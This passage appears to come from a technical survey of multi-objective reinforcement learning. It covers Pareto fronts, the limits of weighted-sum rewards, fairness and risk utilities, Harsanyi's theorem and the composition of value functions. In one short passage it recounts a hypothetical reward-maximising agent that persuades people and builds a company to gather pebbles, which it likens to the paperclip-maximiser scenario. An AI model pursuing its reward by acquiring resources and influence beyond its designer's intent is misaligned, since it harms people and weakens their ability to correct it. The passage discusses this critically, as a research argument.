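The converse allows zero weights because some convex shapes require them. If the front were a quarter circle from (0, 10) to (10, 0), the supporting line at (10, 0) would be vertical, so the second objective would need a weight of zero. Grand-Clément proves that when the achievable set is a polytope, every Pareto-optimal policy has the highest total for some strictly positive weights. The achievable set is a polytope whenever the states and actions are finite and all objectives share the same transition probabilities.

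The same reasoning applies to an unrestricted language model that answers a single prompt. Each possible response has a vector of scores, and a model that samples its responses achieves a weighted average of those vectors. If response length is limited, there are finitely many responses, so the achievable set is again a polytope.

These results hold for a fixed starting state or a fixed distribution over starting states. Lu, Herman and Yu also consider a stricter comparison, in which one policy beats another only if it does at least as well on every objective from every starting state. Fewer policies are beaten under this rule, so more count as Pareto-optimal. These include the policy of tossing a coin in both states, which no weighted sum selects. The difference disappears as the discount factor approaches 1, provided the agent keeps returning to all the states.

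### When the objectives have different transitions

Two rewards in one environment share the same transition probabilities, but a designer may also want a policy that works in two environments where these probabilities differ. Grand-Clément shows that stationary policies may not be enough in that case. In one example, the agent doesn't know which of two environments it is in. In the first, action 1 earns a return of 1 and ends the task, while action 2 earns nothing and lets the agent try again. In the second, action 2 earns a return of 4 and ends the task, while action 1 earns nothing and lets the agent try again. The discount factor is 0.5.

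A stationary agent that picks each action half the time scores about (0.67, 2.67), with one entry for each environment. It wastes time because it may repeat an action that has just failed. An agent that remembers its first action can switch instead. It scores (1, 2) if it tries action 1 first, (0.5, 4) if it tries action 2 first, and (0.75, 3) if it tosses a coin to decide. The coin-tossing agent beats the stationary one in both environments.

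The set of returns that policies with memory can achieve is still convex, so every Pareto-optimal result maximises some weighted sum. When the objectives share transitions, finding the best policy for those weights is an ordinary problem with a single reward. It is much harder when the transitions differ. Even maximising the plain average of two returns is then NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

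### Why training lands on the corners

Even when suitable weights exist, a designer may not be able to use them. Lu, Herman and Yu identify two obstacles, both of which appear in their two-state example. The table gives the values of the example's four deterministic policies, starting from the first state.

| Action in first state | Action in second state | Values | Weight on first objective for which it wins |
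|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (4, 8.5) | below 1/6 |
| 1 | 1 | (6.5, 8) | between 1/6 and 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | (12.5, 2) | above 1/2 |
| 2 | 2 | (10, 2.5) | never |

The last policy is like the middle mining site. No deterministic policy beats it, but a mixture of the second and third policies scores (10, 4.5).

One obstacle is that most algorithms favour deterministic policies. This does no harm with a single reward, because some deterministic policy is always optimal. In this example, which has two objectives, the Pareto front consists of two line segments joining the first three policies. Those three are the only deterministic policies on the front, so an algorithm that returns a deterministic policy misses all the policies between them.

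The other obstacle is numerical, since the segments are optimal only at weights of exactly 1/6 and 1/2, and a tiny error makes a corner optimal instead. A thousand random weights would almost certainly produce only the same three policies. Even with an exact weight, the algorithm may return any policy on the segment, because they all have the same total.

This also affects how a designer tunes the weights. Raising the weight on the first objective from 0.2 to 0.49 does not change the optimal policy, but raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 moves the result from (6.5, 8) to (12.5, 2). *SURF* (2026) addresses the related problem of adjusting the weight to spread the solutions evenly along the front.

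A designer who knows the transition probabilities may be able to compute the whole front instead of searching for weights. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) describes the front's structure for problems that minimise long-run average costs. The paper assumes finitely many states and actions, and that every stationary policy eventually settles into a single group of states. Under these assumptions, each corner of the front comes from a deterministic policy, and policies at neighbouring corners differ in one state. A policy on the edge between them needs to randomise only in that state.

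The right odds for this randomisation depend on how often the two policies visit the state. Suppose the designer wants a share $b$ of the first policy's result and $1-b$ of the second's. If the policies spend fractions $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ of their time in the state where they differ, the agent should take the first policy's action there with probability

$$p = \frac{b\,\nu_1}{b\,\nu_1 + (1-b)\,\nu_2}.$$

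If the first policy spends 40% of its time in that state and the second spends 20%, an even mix of their results requires $p = 2/3$. Luo and Pappas also prove that with $K$ objectives, any point on the front is a mixture of at most $K$ deterministic policies. They apply the results to a sensor that must save energy while keeping a remote estimate accurate, and find the exact front without solving any decision processes.

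### A test with hidden treasure

*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) measured how many solutions a weighted sum finds in practice. In the first environment, a submarine searches for treasure. More distant treasures are worth more, but the submarine loses a point for every step. The Pareto front has ten solutions and bends inward, as in the mining example.

They trained an agent with each of 11 weightings, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and averaged the results over ten trials. They did the same with the Chebyshev function, a nonlinear way to combine objectives. For comparison, they ran Pareto Q-learning, which searches for many trade-offs in a single run without weights. Hypervolume measures the area between the solutions found and a fixed poor result, so higher is better.

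| Method | Solutions found | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev function | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |
| True front | 10 | 801.84 |

The weighted sum found only the two ends of the front, which score (1, −1) and (18.61, −8.64) after discounting. Its hypervolume was still 777.66, or 97% of the maximum, because the more valuable treasure alone accounts for about 770 of that. A designer who looked only at hypervolume would not notice that eight of the ten trade-offs were missing.

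An agent that can randomise between runs can mix those two ends to outperform one of the solutions that the weighted sum missed. If it goes for the distant treasure on a third of its runs and the nearest one on the rest, it averages 6.87 in treasure with a time penalty of 3.55, while the missed solution gets 6.78 with a penalty of 7.46. The missed solutions still matter to someone who needs a moderate treasure every time or can't accept a random policy.

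The second environment had three objectives and an unknown Pareto front. Shah and Jeewa trained with 64 weightings, but their results table lists only 12 distinct solutions for the weighted sum and 9 for the Chebyshev function, while their text gives 14 and 11. The geometry leads us to expect repeated solutions, since each corner of the front is optimal for a range of weights. But geometry may not explain all of the loss, because both methods also found solutions during training that they did not retain.

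### Rounding off the corners

Lu, Herman and Yu propose changing the reward so that the front has no flat edges. At each step they add the same bonus, $\alpha f(\pi(s))$, to every objective. The function $f$ depends on the policy's action probabilities and is strongly concave, so a mixture of two different sets of probabilities always gives a larger bonus than the average of their separate bonuses. Their main choice is entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely, so the bonus breaks ties along an edge in favour of random policies.

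By their Proposition 5, each set of weights now has exactly one optimal vector of values, which changes continuously with the weights. Every point on the new front is also optimal for some weights.

In the mining example with an entropy bonus, the best policy chooses each site with a probability proportional to $e^{\text{total}/\alpha}$. The KL penalty from the previous section gives the same policy when the reference policy visits all three sites equally often. The table gives the expected kilos of copper and zinc, excluding the bonus.

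| Weight on copper | No bonus | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | tie | (5.00, 5.00) | (4.84, 4.84) |
| 0.51 | (10, 0) | (8.81, 1.19) | (5.27, 4.42) |
| 0.60 | (10, 0) | (10.00, 0.00) | (8.30, 1.49) |

With $\alpha = 1$, small changes in the weight produce small changes in the result, so the designer can adjust the weight to reach a balance. However, when the weights are equal, the truck wastes about 16% of its trips on the middle site. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the waste almost disappears, but changing the weight by 0.01 again changes the result greatly.

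Lu, Herman and Yu built this bonus into an algorithm called CAPQL and tested it on four simulated robots. They split each robot's usual reward into parts, such as moving forward and saving effort, and compared CAPQL with other methods that use weighted sums. CAPQL reached higher average returns on all four robots and learned faster. Its results also varied less between runs than those of the only other method that could choose from a continuous range of actions. In tests on one robot, a stronger bonus made training more stable, but final performance fell at $\alpha = 0.8$.

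These tests measured the weighted return for random weights, all fairly close to equal. They show that the bonus makes training easier, but they didn't measure how much of the front each method covered. The evidence on coverage comes from the small two-state example, where CAPQL learned policies along the entire front and the version without a bonus jumped between corners.

### How limited capacity brings the gaps back

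The convexity proof assumes that the policy can set its action probabilities separately in every state. A small network can't always do this. Suppose the truck's controller has a single adjustable number, $u$. It drives north with probability $u$, digs in the north with probability $u$, and digs in the south with probability $1-u$. Its expected yield is $(10u^2,\ 10(1-u)^2)$.

Every setting of $u$ is Pareto-optimal within this class, since raising it gains copper and loses zinc. But the weighted total,

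$$10wu^2 + 10(1-w)(1-u)^2,$$

curves upward in $u$, so its maximum is always at $u = 0$ or $u = 1$. The balanced setting yields (2.5, 2.5), and no weights select it. The policy is random, yet the sum misses everything between the two extremes.

Lu, Wang and colleagues describe a similar problem in language models, arguing that a model's parameters affect its objectives in a highly nonlinear way. But nonlinearity alone does not create gaps. When the truck can set its action probabilities freely, its yield is also a nonlinear function of them, and its achievable set is still convex. Their geometric argument shows that a weighted sum misses any part of a front that bends inward, but not that a large language model's front has such a part.

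Hu and colleagues study a linear network in which $k$ tasks compete if they share fewer than $k$ features. For the two extreme cases, a single feature and $k-1$ features, they work out when this limited capacity causes gaps.

In this example, three tasks and one feature are vectors of length 1. A task's score is the square of the inner product between its vector and the feature. The inner product is squared because a task's output layer can multiply the feature by a negative number, so a feature that points the opposite way is just as useful.

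Suppose the inner product between every pair of task arrows is −0.2. One feature scores 0.36 on all three tasks, and no other feature improves on this for one task without lowering another's score. A second feature scores (0.8, 0.2, 0.2), and by symmetry two others favour the second and third tasks in the same way. These three lopsided features average 0.4 on every task. So for any weights that sum to 1, at least one of them has a weighted total of 0.4 or more, and the balanced feature, with 0.36, never has the highest total.

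If every inner product were +0.2 instead, equal weights would select a balanced feature with a score of about 0.47 on each task. Hu and colleagues prove that, with one feature, a weighted sum reaches the whole front if the designer can reverse some of the task arrows so that no pair has a negative inner product. They prove that this condition is also necessary under two technical assumptions, which they can drop when there are three tasks. With three tasks, reversing one arrow changes the sign of two of the three inner products, so three negative ones can never all become positive.

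When there is one fewer feature than there are tasks, the same kind of condition applies to the inverse of the matrix of inner products. In the example, adding a second feature closes the gaps for the tasks with inner products of −0.2, which meet the condition, but opens new gaps for the tasks with inner products of +0.2, which fail it. More capacity is guaranteed to remove the gaps only when there is enough for every task.

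A weighted sum is most likely to miss balanced trade-offs. Each combination of signs between the feature and the tasks gives a curved surface of possible scores, and the achievable set joins these surfaces. With one feature and three tasks, there are four surfaces. They can form a valley where they meet, as they do at (0.36, 0.36, 0.36), and a supporting line or plane can't touch the bottom. The feature that is best for a single task lies at an extreme of the front, where some weights always reach it.

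The condition for one feature is also unlikely to hold by chance when there are many tasks. If the arrows for $k$ tasks are drawn independently from a distribution symmetric around zero, the condition holds with probability $2^{-O(k^2)}$.

Hu and colleagues tested the prediction on robot data, using three tasks that each predict one torque from positions, velocities and accelerations. These tasks fail the condition for one feature. They fitted the model with 100,000 random weightings, and the solutions gathered near the corners of the front and along parts of its edges, leaving a large central region empty. Two methods that combine the tasks' gradients instead of fixing weights did find balanced solutions in that region, so the model could achieve them.

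This is strong evidence for small linear models, but much weaker evidence for language models. The theory covers linear networks of two extreme sizes and assumes that all tasks share the same inputs, whereas a language model usually gets different prompts for different skills. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge experiments on modern networks in which well-tuned weighted sums matched or beat more elaborate methods, and say theory has yet to explain those results.

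Randomising closes the gaps here too. If a system picks one of several trained networks at random for each input, its expected scores are averages of the networks' scores, so the set of achievable expected scores becomes convex again. In the three-task example, choosing among the lopsided networks with equal probability gives every task an expected score of 0.4, compared with 0.36 for the balanced network. But the system has to store three networks, and each input still goes to a network that does well on one task and badly on the other two.

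## Which goals can no fixed set of weights express?

A policy's rewards can be balanced on average even when each single result is lopsided. Whether that is enough depends on the designer's preferences, which define the intended optimum. Some preferences don't correspond to any fixed set of weights, even when weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal policy.

### The average result or the result of each run

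A utility function turns a vector of scores into one number that measures how much the designer values those scores. Suppose the mining company's utility is the smaller of its two yields, because its customers buy copper and zinc in equal amounts. If a coin toss decides where the truck goes, the truck brings back (10, 0) half the time and (0, 10) the other half. The average yield is (5, 5), which has a utility of 5. But each trip has a utility of 0, so the average utility is 0.

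The middle site yields (4, 4) on every trip, so its utility is 4 by either measure. A company that stores its minerals and sells them at the end of the year should toss the coin, but one that must fill an order from each trip should use the middle site.

Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, point out that the utility of the average suits decisions that repeat many times but guarantees nothing about any particular run. If the utility function is concave, the utility of the average score vector is never lower than the average of the vectors' utilities. The smaller of two scores is a concave function.

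Dornheim (2022) notes in *gTLO* that the two measures are equal for a weighted sum. Weights therefore can't distinguish the two companies. They also can't express either company's goal, because no weights make the coin toss or the middle site the only optimum.

### Why a policy may need to remember

With a weighted sum, the rewards an agent has already received add the same amount to the total whatever it does next, so it can ignore them. This isn't true of other utilities. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) gives an example in which an agent has collected (10, 0) and has a final choice between (0, 10) and (5, 5). If the utility is again the smaller score, (5, 5) is better judged by future rewards alone, with a utility of 5 against 0. But it would bring the totals to (15, 5), with a utility of 5, whereas (0, 10) would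 bring them to (10, 10), with a utility of 10.

An agent that has collected nothing should choose (5, 5). If it faces the choice in the same state as an agent that has already collected something, no policy that depends only on the current state is right for both.

Peng and colleagues give an example with a taxi that starts in neighbourhood A and has three time steps left. A ride within A or B takes one step, and so does the drive from A to B. The taxi can complete three rides in A, two in B, or one in each, for scores of (3, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). If the weights sum to 1, the balanced plan totals 1 and is never selected, because one of the other two plans always totals at least 1.2. The balanced plan also requires the taxi to act differently in the same place, first giving a ride in A and then driving to B.

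The remedy is to make the rewards received so far part of the state. Let $\mathbf{R}$ be the vector of those rewards, discounted and added up, let $t$ be the number of steps left out of $T$, and let $u$ be the utility function. Peng and colleagues prove that the best achievable average utility satisfies

$$V^*(s, \mathbf{R}, t) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; V^*\big(s',\ \mathbf{R} + \gamma^{T-t}\,\mathbf{r}(s,a),\ t-1\big),$$

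with $V^*(s, \mathbf{R}, 0) = u(\mathbf{R})$. The utility function enters only at the end of the run, when the totals are known. On the larger state, maximising average utility is an ordinary problem with one reward, which the agent receives at the end.

The larger state requires a lot of computation. Peng and colleagues round the accumulated rewards to a grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of objectives. With 100 steps and a grid spacing of 1, their upper bound on the number of combinations of past rewards is 10,000 for two objectives and 10 billion for five.

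Peng and colleagues tested the method on a simulated taxi that serves several queues of passengers, with each queue as one objective. When the utility was the score of the worst-served queue, a weighted sum with equal weights scored 0 for every number of queues, so it always left at least one queue unserved. With five queues, the new method averaged 1.70. With two queues, it scored 3.00, while a simpler method that spent half the time on each queue's best policy averaged 4.07, so the new method missed the optimum. The tests used a coarser grid than the method's guarantee requires.

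### The Chebyshev combination

Another approach keeps the weights but changes what they multiply. The Chebyshev combination starts from the best value $V_i^*$ that any policy reaches on each objective, and selects the policy whose largest weighted shortfall from those values is smallest. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, write the quantity to minimise as

$$\max_i\ \lambda_i\,\big(V_i^* + \iota - V_i^\pi\big),$$

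where the $\lambda_i$ are the weights and $\iota$ is a tiny positive constant, which the following examples ignore.

In the mining example, the best value is 10 for each mineral. With equal weights, the middle site has a weighted shortfall of 3 on both minerals, while each outer site has a weighted shortfall of 5 on one of them. The middle site is therefore the best deterministic policy, and remains so for any weight on copper between 0.375 and 0.625.

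If the truck can randomise, the best policy goes north with a probability equal to the weight on copper. The table compares this policy's average yields of copper and zinc with those of the policy that maximises the weighted sum.

| Weight on copper | Weighted sum | Chebyshev combination |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | (0, 10) | (4, 6) |
| 0.50 | tie | (5, 5) |
| 0.51 | (10, 0) | (5.1, 4.9) |
| 0.60 | (10, 0) | (6, 4) |

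Qiu and colleagues recommend the method partly because different weights pick out different points even where the Pareto front is flat.

They also prove that every Pareto-optimal policy minimises the largest weighted shortfall for some positive weights, whether or not the policy class allows randomness. However, some policies that are not Pareto-optimal do so too. Suppose two further sites yielded (6, 6) and (6, 8). With equal weights, both would have a largest weighted shortfall of 2, so the method could return the first site even though the second is better. Maximising a weighted sum with positive weights always returns a Pareto-optimal policy. Qiu and colleagues prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal if it is the only minimiser, and they analyse a smoothed version of the formula that more reliably separates Pareto-optimal policies from the others.

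The best values $V_i^*$ are usually unknown, so *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé, 2013), which brought the method into reinforcement learning, used the best value seen so far plus a small constant. On the submarine's treasure hunt, its Chebyshev agent reached a hypervolume of 938, compared with 762 for a weighted sum. In Shah and Jeewa's later test on the same task, the Chebyshev function did only slightly better than the weighted sum. One possible reason is that these agents apply the formula to estimated future rewards at each step, but the largest shortfall doesn't add up over steps as a weighted sum does.

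The maximum also has kinks, which make it hard to optimise directly. Qiu and colleagues turn the problem into a game in which a second set of weights shifts towards whichever objective has the largest weighted shortfall, while the policy adapts. The number of samples their algorithm needs to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$. The algorithm works only for random policies, and they leave deterministic ones as an open question.

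### Utilities that favour fairness

If each objective is one user's benefit, a designer may want extra benefit to count for more when it goes to someone who has little. *Joint Optimization of Concave Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Agarwal and Aggarwal, 2022) studies concave utilities of the average returns. One of its examples is a wireless network that serves several users, where the utility is the sum of the logarithms of the users' values. With two users, values of (5, 5) have a utility of 3.22 and values of (8, 2) have a utility of 2.77, although both pairs add up to 10.

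The designer can't apply the logarithm to the rewards at each step, because a user who receives nothing at a step has a reward of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The designer has to average the rewards first and then take the logarithm, so the objective is a utility of the average.

If $f$ is the utility function and $J_m$ is the value for user $m$, the direction of improvement is

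$$\nabla_\theta f = \sum_m \frac{\partial f}{\partial J_m}\, \nabla_\theta J_m.$$

At any moment, training therefore follows a weighted sum, but the weights depend on the current policy. For the logarithm, the weights are $1/J_m$. At (8, 2) they are 0.125 and 0.5, so the worse-off user counts four times as much. At (5, 5) they are equal, but equal weights fixed from the start would not favor (5, 5) over (8, 2).

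The agent has to estimate these weights from sample runs, and the estimates are wrong on average because $f$ is not linear. Bai and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks with more runs. Under their assumptions, training comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible utility after a number of runs proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$, the same dependence on $\varepsilon$ as for an ordinary policy gradient.

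Siddique and colleagues use the generalised Gini function, which sorts the scores from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the utility is 2 for (10, 0), 4 for (4, 4) and 5 for (5, 5). They argue that some ordinary weighted sum always has a fair optimum among its best policies. In the mining example, this is true only if the truck can choose a site by tossing a coin. Otherwise the fairest choice is the middle site, which is not optimal under any ordinary weighted sum.

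In one of their experiments, an agent managed a simulated habitat where sea otters eat an endangered shellfish, the northern abalone. Fairness meant keeping both populations up. An agent that remembered past rewards achieved a higher fairness score than one that did not, and adding random choices raised the score further.

### Harsanyi's case for weighted sums

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that gives a principled argument for weighted sums, beyond their convenience. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) restates the theorem for policies. The theorem assumes that the preferences for each objective, and the overall preferences, satisfy the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. These require a consistent ranking of options, including gambles, that doesn't jump when probabilities change slightly.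 They also require independence, which means that if one option is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed with the same chance of a third.

Harsanyi's remaining assumption is Pareto indifference, which means that two options are equally good overall if they are equally good for every objective. If all these assumptions hold, the overall value must be a weighted sum of the separate values, plus a constant.

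A designer who rejects weighted sums must therefore reject at least one assumption. The company that judges by the smaller of its average yields rejects independence, which implies that a gamble between two equally bad options is just as bad as either one. The company assigns the northern and southern sites a utility of 0 each, but it assigns a coin toss between them a utility of 5.

The company that judges each trip separately rejects Pareto indifference. A coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) averages 5 kilos of each mineral, and so does one between (10, 10) and (0, 0). The two tosses are therefore equally good for copper and equally good for zinc, but the first has an average utility of 0 and the second has an average utility of 5.

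Pareto indifference is more convincing when the objectives belong to different people, each of whom cares only about their own expected benefit, than when they are qualities of one product. Suppose one language model gives answers that are both correct and safe half the time, and neither the rest of the time. Another gives answers that are correct but unsafe half the time, and safe but incorrect the rest of the time. The models have the same average correctness and the same average safety, but only the first is useful to someone who needs answers with both qualities.

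The theorem also assumes that all the preferences use the same probabilities, and Pitis notes that it fails when people disagree about how likely the outcomes are. It guarantees positive weights only under the stronger assumption that whatever is better for everyone is better overall, and it doesn't determine what the weights are.

### Objectives with different discount factors

Harsanyi's theorem concerns choices made at a single moment. Pitis shows that its weights cannot stay fixed over time if the objectives have different discount factors. In his example, an agent can work or play each day. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, so it is worth half as much for each day it is delayed. Work gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by discounting each objective at its own rate and adding the results.

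| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. Judged from today, playing tomorrow as well would add 0.25 but lose 0.27 from work. Once tomorrow arrives, though, playing that day adds 0.5 and loses only 0.3, so the agent plays again. It makes the same choice every day and ends up with the worst of the four plans.

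A fixed weighted sum of the daily rewards with a single discount factor would avoid the reversal, but it couldn't produce the best plan either. The agent is always in the same state, so the action with the higher weighted reward is best every day. To play exactly once, the agent would have to remember whether it had already played.

Pitis proves that the difficulty is general. No way of combining objectives that ignores history can satisfy Harsanyi's assumptions together with three further requirements. Preferences must be dynamically consistent, meaning that today's ranking of tomorrow's options matches tomorrow's ranking of them. Every objective must have some influence, and the method must work for any combination of objectives, including ones with different discount factors.

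The core of the proof is short. By Harsanyi's theorem, the overall value is a sum with weights $w_i$. One step into the future, objective $i$ contributes $w_i\gamma_i$ times its next value, because it has its own discount factor $\gamma_i$. But if the overall preferences are consistent, they have one discount factor $\gamma_\Sigma$, and the same contribution must be $w_i\gamma_\Sigma$ times that value. Both can hold only if

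$$w_i\gamma_i = w_i\gamma_\Sigma \quad \text{for every } i,$$

so all the discount factors must be equal.

To fix this, Pitis proposes multiplying each objective's weight by its own discount factor after every step. If both weights start at 1, after a day of play they are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth $0.9 \times 3 = 2.70$. Playing once more and then working is worth $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 2.70 = 2.68$, so the agent keeps to its plan. This adds only one number per objective to the state, to record how far its weight has changed.

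The repair leaves the overall discount factor undetermined, and Pitis treats how to choose it as an open ethical question. The repair also makes the first day's preferences govern all later decisions. After ten days, the weight on play is less than 0.3% of the weight on work, even if the agent's owner has come to value an occasional day off.

As a compromise, Pitis suggests letting the influence of past preferences fade. He tests this in a version of the example where the owner's preferences gradually shift towards playing now and then. With one setting, the agent plays once, works for 23 days and then plays every tenth day. Judged by the owner's preferences on the first day, this schedule is worth 3.163, close to the maximum of 3.200.

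### Is a single reward enough?

These results bear on a wider dispute. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposed that we can understand intelligence and its abilities as serving the maximisation of a single numerical reward. It said that such a reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and it regarded methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases.

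Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that vector rewards are the more general case, since a single reward is a vector with one entry. They argued that weighted sums miss some trade-offs, and that no single number can represent a strict order of priority. They also argued that an agent that learns about each reward separately can adapt quickly when priorities change, while an agent that has only seen the total lacks the information to do so.

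Vamplew and colleagues draw part of their case from biology. Evolution selects for reproduction, but animals have separate drives such as hunger and thirst, and the brain assigns a higher value to food when the animal is hungry. This is weaker evidence against a single reward than it seems, because hunger is part of the animal's state, and a single reward that depends on the state could raise the value of food in the same way. They accept that an agent with one reward might develop several internal drives, as animals did, but think it more practical to build them in. They also concede that a single reward is enough for an agent to acquire knowledge, imitate others and develop a basic language.

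Vamplew and colleagues are also concerned about safety. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for each round pebble it collects, which learns to use tools, persuade people and build a company to collect more. Vamplew and colleagues compare this agent to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes all available resources to make paperclips. They argue that separate objectives make it easier for people to see which trade-off an agent made and to correct it.

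The lecture slides *Reward 2022* (2022) present the proposal alongside Richard Sutton's older reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single reward. Sutton's hypothesis concerns which goals a reward can express, whereas Silver and colleagues make a claim about how intelligence arises. An agent could become highly intelligent while pursuing a goal that leaves out much of what its designer wants.

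*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the most direct evidence on which goals a reward can express. Skalse and Abate consider rewards that depend only on the current state and action. They define a task as a complete ranking of policies, because training rarely finds the best policy and the reward should also rank the others correctly. Their first theorem covers rankings that depend only on the policies' average returns on several objectives. If any single reward produces such a ranking, so does some weighted sum of the objectives' rewards.

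The value of any single reward is a linear function of the policy's occupancy measure. If the reward ranks policies only by their values on the objectives, policies with the same objective values must also have the same value under that reward. The reward's value must then be a weighted sum of the objectives' values plus a constant.

Apart from trivial cases, this rules out several common goals. A single reward cannot rank policies by their lowest average score or by how many objectives reach a target. It also cannot express the goal of maximising one objective once another has reached a minimum level.

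Fixed weights also cannot express strict priority, because a large enough gain on a secondary objective outweighs a small loss on the main one. Limits on the rewards can preserve part of the priority. For language models that search for information before answering questions, *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) scores each answer from 0 to 1 and adds a bonus of at most 0.25 for progress in finding information. A perfect answer therefore always earns more than one that scores 0, but an answer that scores 0.5 with the full bonus earns more than one that scores 0.7 with no bonus. Another way to set a priority is gating, which gives a bonus only once the model has earned the main reward.

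The theorem restricts the designer less if they only need the right policy to rank first. Skalse and Abate show that every deterministic policy whose actions depend only on the current state is optimal under some reward. The mining company could give the truck a reward of 1 for going to the middle site. But this reward is not a weighted sum of copper and zinc, and to choose it the company must already know which policy it wants.

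Skalse and Abate's second theorem concerns risk. A cautious designer might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. A utility equal to the square root of the return would express this preference, because the certain option has a utility of 2.24 and the gamble has an average utility of 1.66. They prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, no reward based on the current state and action can turn every possible return into its square root, or apply any other such curve. With such a utility, whether the next gamble is worthwhile may depend on how much the agent has already won.

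Skalse and Abate note an exception for environments shaped like a tree, where each state can be reached in only one way and so determines the whole history. They give it little importance because designing the reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment. But a language model's state includes all the text so far, so text generation has this structure. A reward at the end can therefore be any function of the finished response's scores, including their minimum.

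Silver and colleagues' claims about risk and trade-offs over time are therefore right if the state records enough of the past. Recording more of the past doesn't help with goals that depend on averages over many runs, such as fairness between users. Under any single reward, even one that depends on the whole history, a coin toss between two policies scores the average of their totals, so it can never rank above both. The company that sells at the end of the year does rank it above both.

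Vamplew and colleagues are right that fixed weights can't express many reasonable goals. They also claim that methods based on vectors of rewards can directly optimise any utility. The methods of Peng and colleagues and Bai and colleagues support this only in part. The computation needed for Peng and colleagues' method grows exponentially with the number of objectives, and the guarantee for Bai and colleagues' method requires a concave utility.

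The last class of goals Skalse and Abate consider is modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does, such as "always be able to return to the start". In a known building, the designer can list the rooms that have a way back and penalise the agent for entering any others. The same list may be wrong in a second building, where a door on the route locks behind the agent. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any particular environment, some ordinary reward expresses a given modal task, but that no single reward works in every environment unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible. Adding more rewards of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because each one still depends only on what the agent does and where it goes.

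## Can skills be learned separately and then added together?

Vamplew and colleagues argued that an agent that learns about each reward separately can adapt quickly when priorities change. Ideally, a designer would train one learner per reward and then add up what they had learned with any set of weights, instead of training a new policy for each set. The method succeeds if the combined agent follows the policy that maximises the weighted sum. With positive weights that policy is Pareto-optimal, but it may not maximise every reward at once, and it may not be the policy the designer intended.

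Whether separately learned skills can be added together depends on what the designer adds. The sum is exact if all the learners estimate how well one common policy does, but it can be badly wrong if each estimates the best it could do on its own. For language models trained with a KL penalty, there is another method that is exact, at least in theory.

### Adding values instead of recommendations

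*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) proposed an agent built from several learners, each with its own reward. At every step, each learner sends a central arbitrator an action value for every available action. The action value is the learner's estimate of the return on its own reward if the agent takes that action now. The arbitrator adds the learners' values for each action and chooses the action with the highest sum.

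A simpler design, in which each learner recommends one action, can miss a good compromise. *Policy composition in reinforcement learning via multi-objective policy optimization* (Mishra, Anand and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a single decision and three actions. One reward is 0.6, 0.4 and 0 for the three actions, and the other is 0, 0.4 and 0.6. One learner would recommend the first action and the other the third, each of which totals 0.6. Neither would recommend the second, which totals 0.8. Adding the learners' values finds the second action, provided the rewards are on comparable scales. If the second reward were ten times larger, the third action would have the highest total.

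When an agent makes several decisions in a row, an action's value also depends on what the agent does next. Let $Q_i^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected return on reward $i$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$. If every learner evaluates the same policy, the action values of the weighted sum are

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\, Q_i^\pi(s,a).$$

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) proves this using the linearity of expectation, which also gives the earlier identity for whole policies.

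### Settle or wait

Many learners evaluate their own separate policies instead of a common one. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the optimal action value, which is the return from taking an action and then making the best possible choices for the learner's own reward. With several learners, each one estimates this return as if it will control all later choices.

Suppose an agent has two rewards, each with a weight of 1, and neither is discounted. The agent can settle or wait. Settling gives 0.6 on each reward and ends the task. Waiting gives nothing immediately but leads to a choice between (1, 0) and (0, 1).

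| Action | First learner's optimal value | Second learner's optimal value | Sum | Total the agent can really get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Wait | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Each learner values waiting at 1, the first because it would then choose (1, 0) and the second because it would choose (0, 1). The agent can choose only one of these, so waiting is worth 1 in total. The arbitrator adds the two learners' values and gets 2, so it waits and ends up with less than it would have got by settling.

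With non-negative weights, this kind of error is always in the same direction:

$$\sum_i w_i \max_a Q_i(s,a) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_i w_i\, Q_i(s,a).$$

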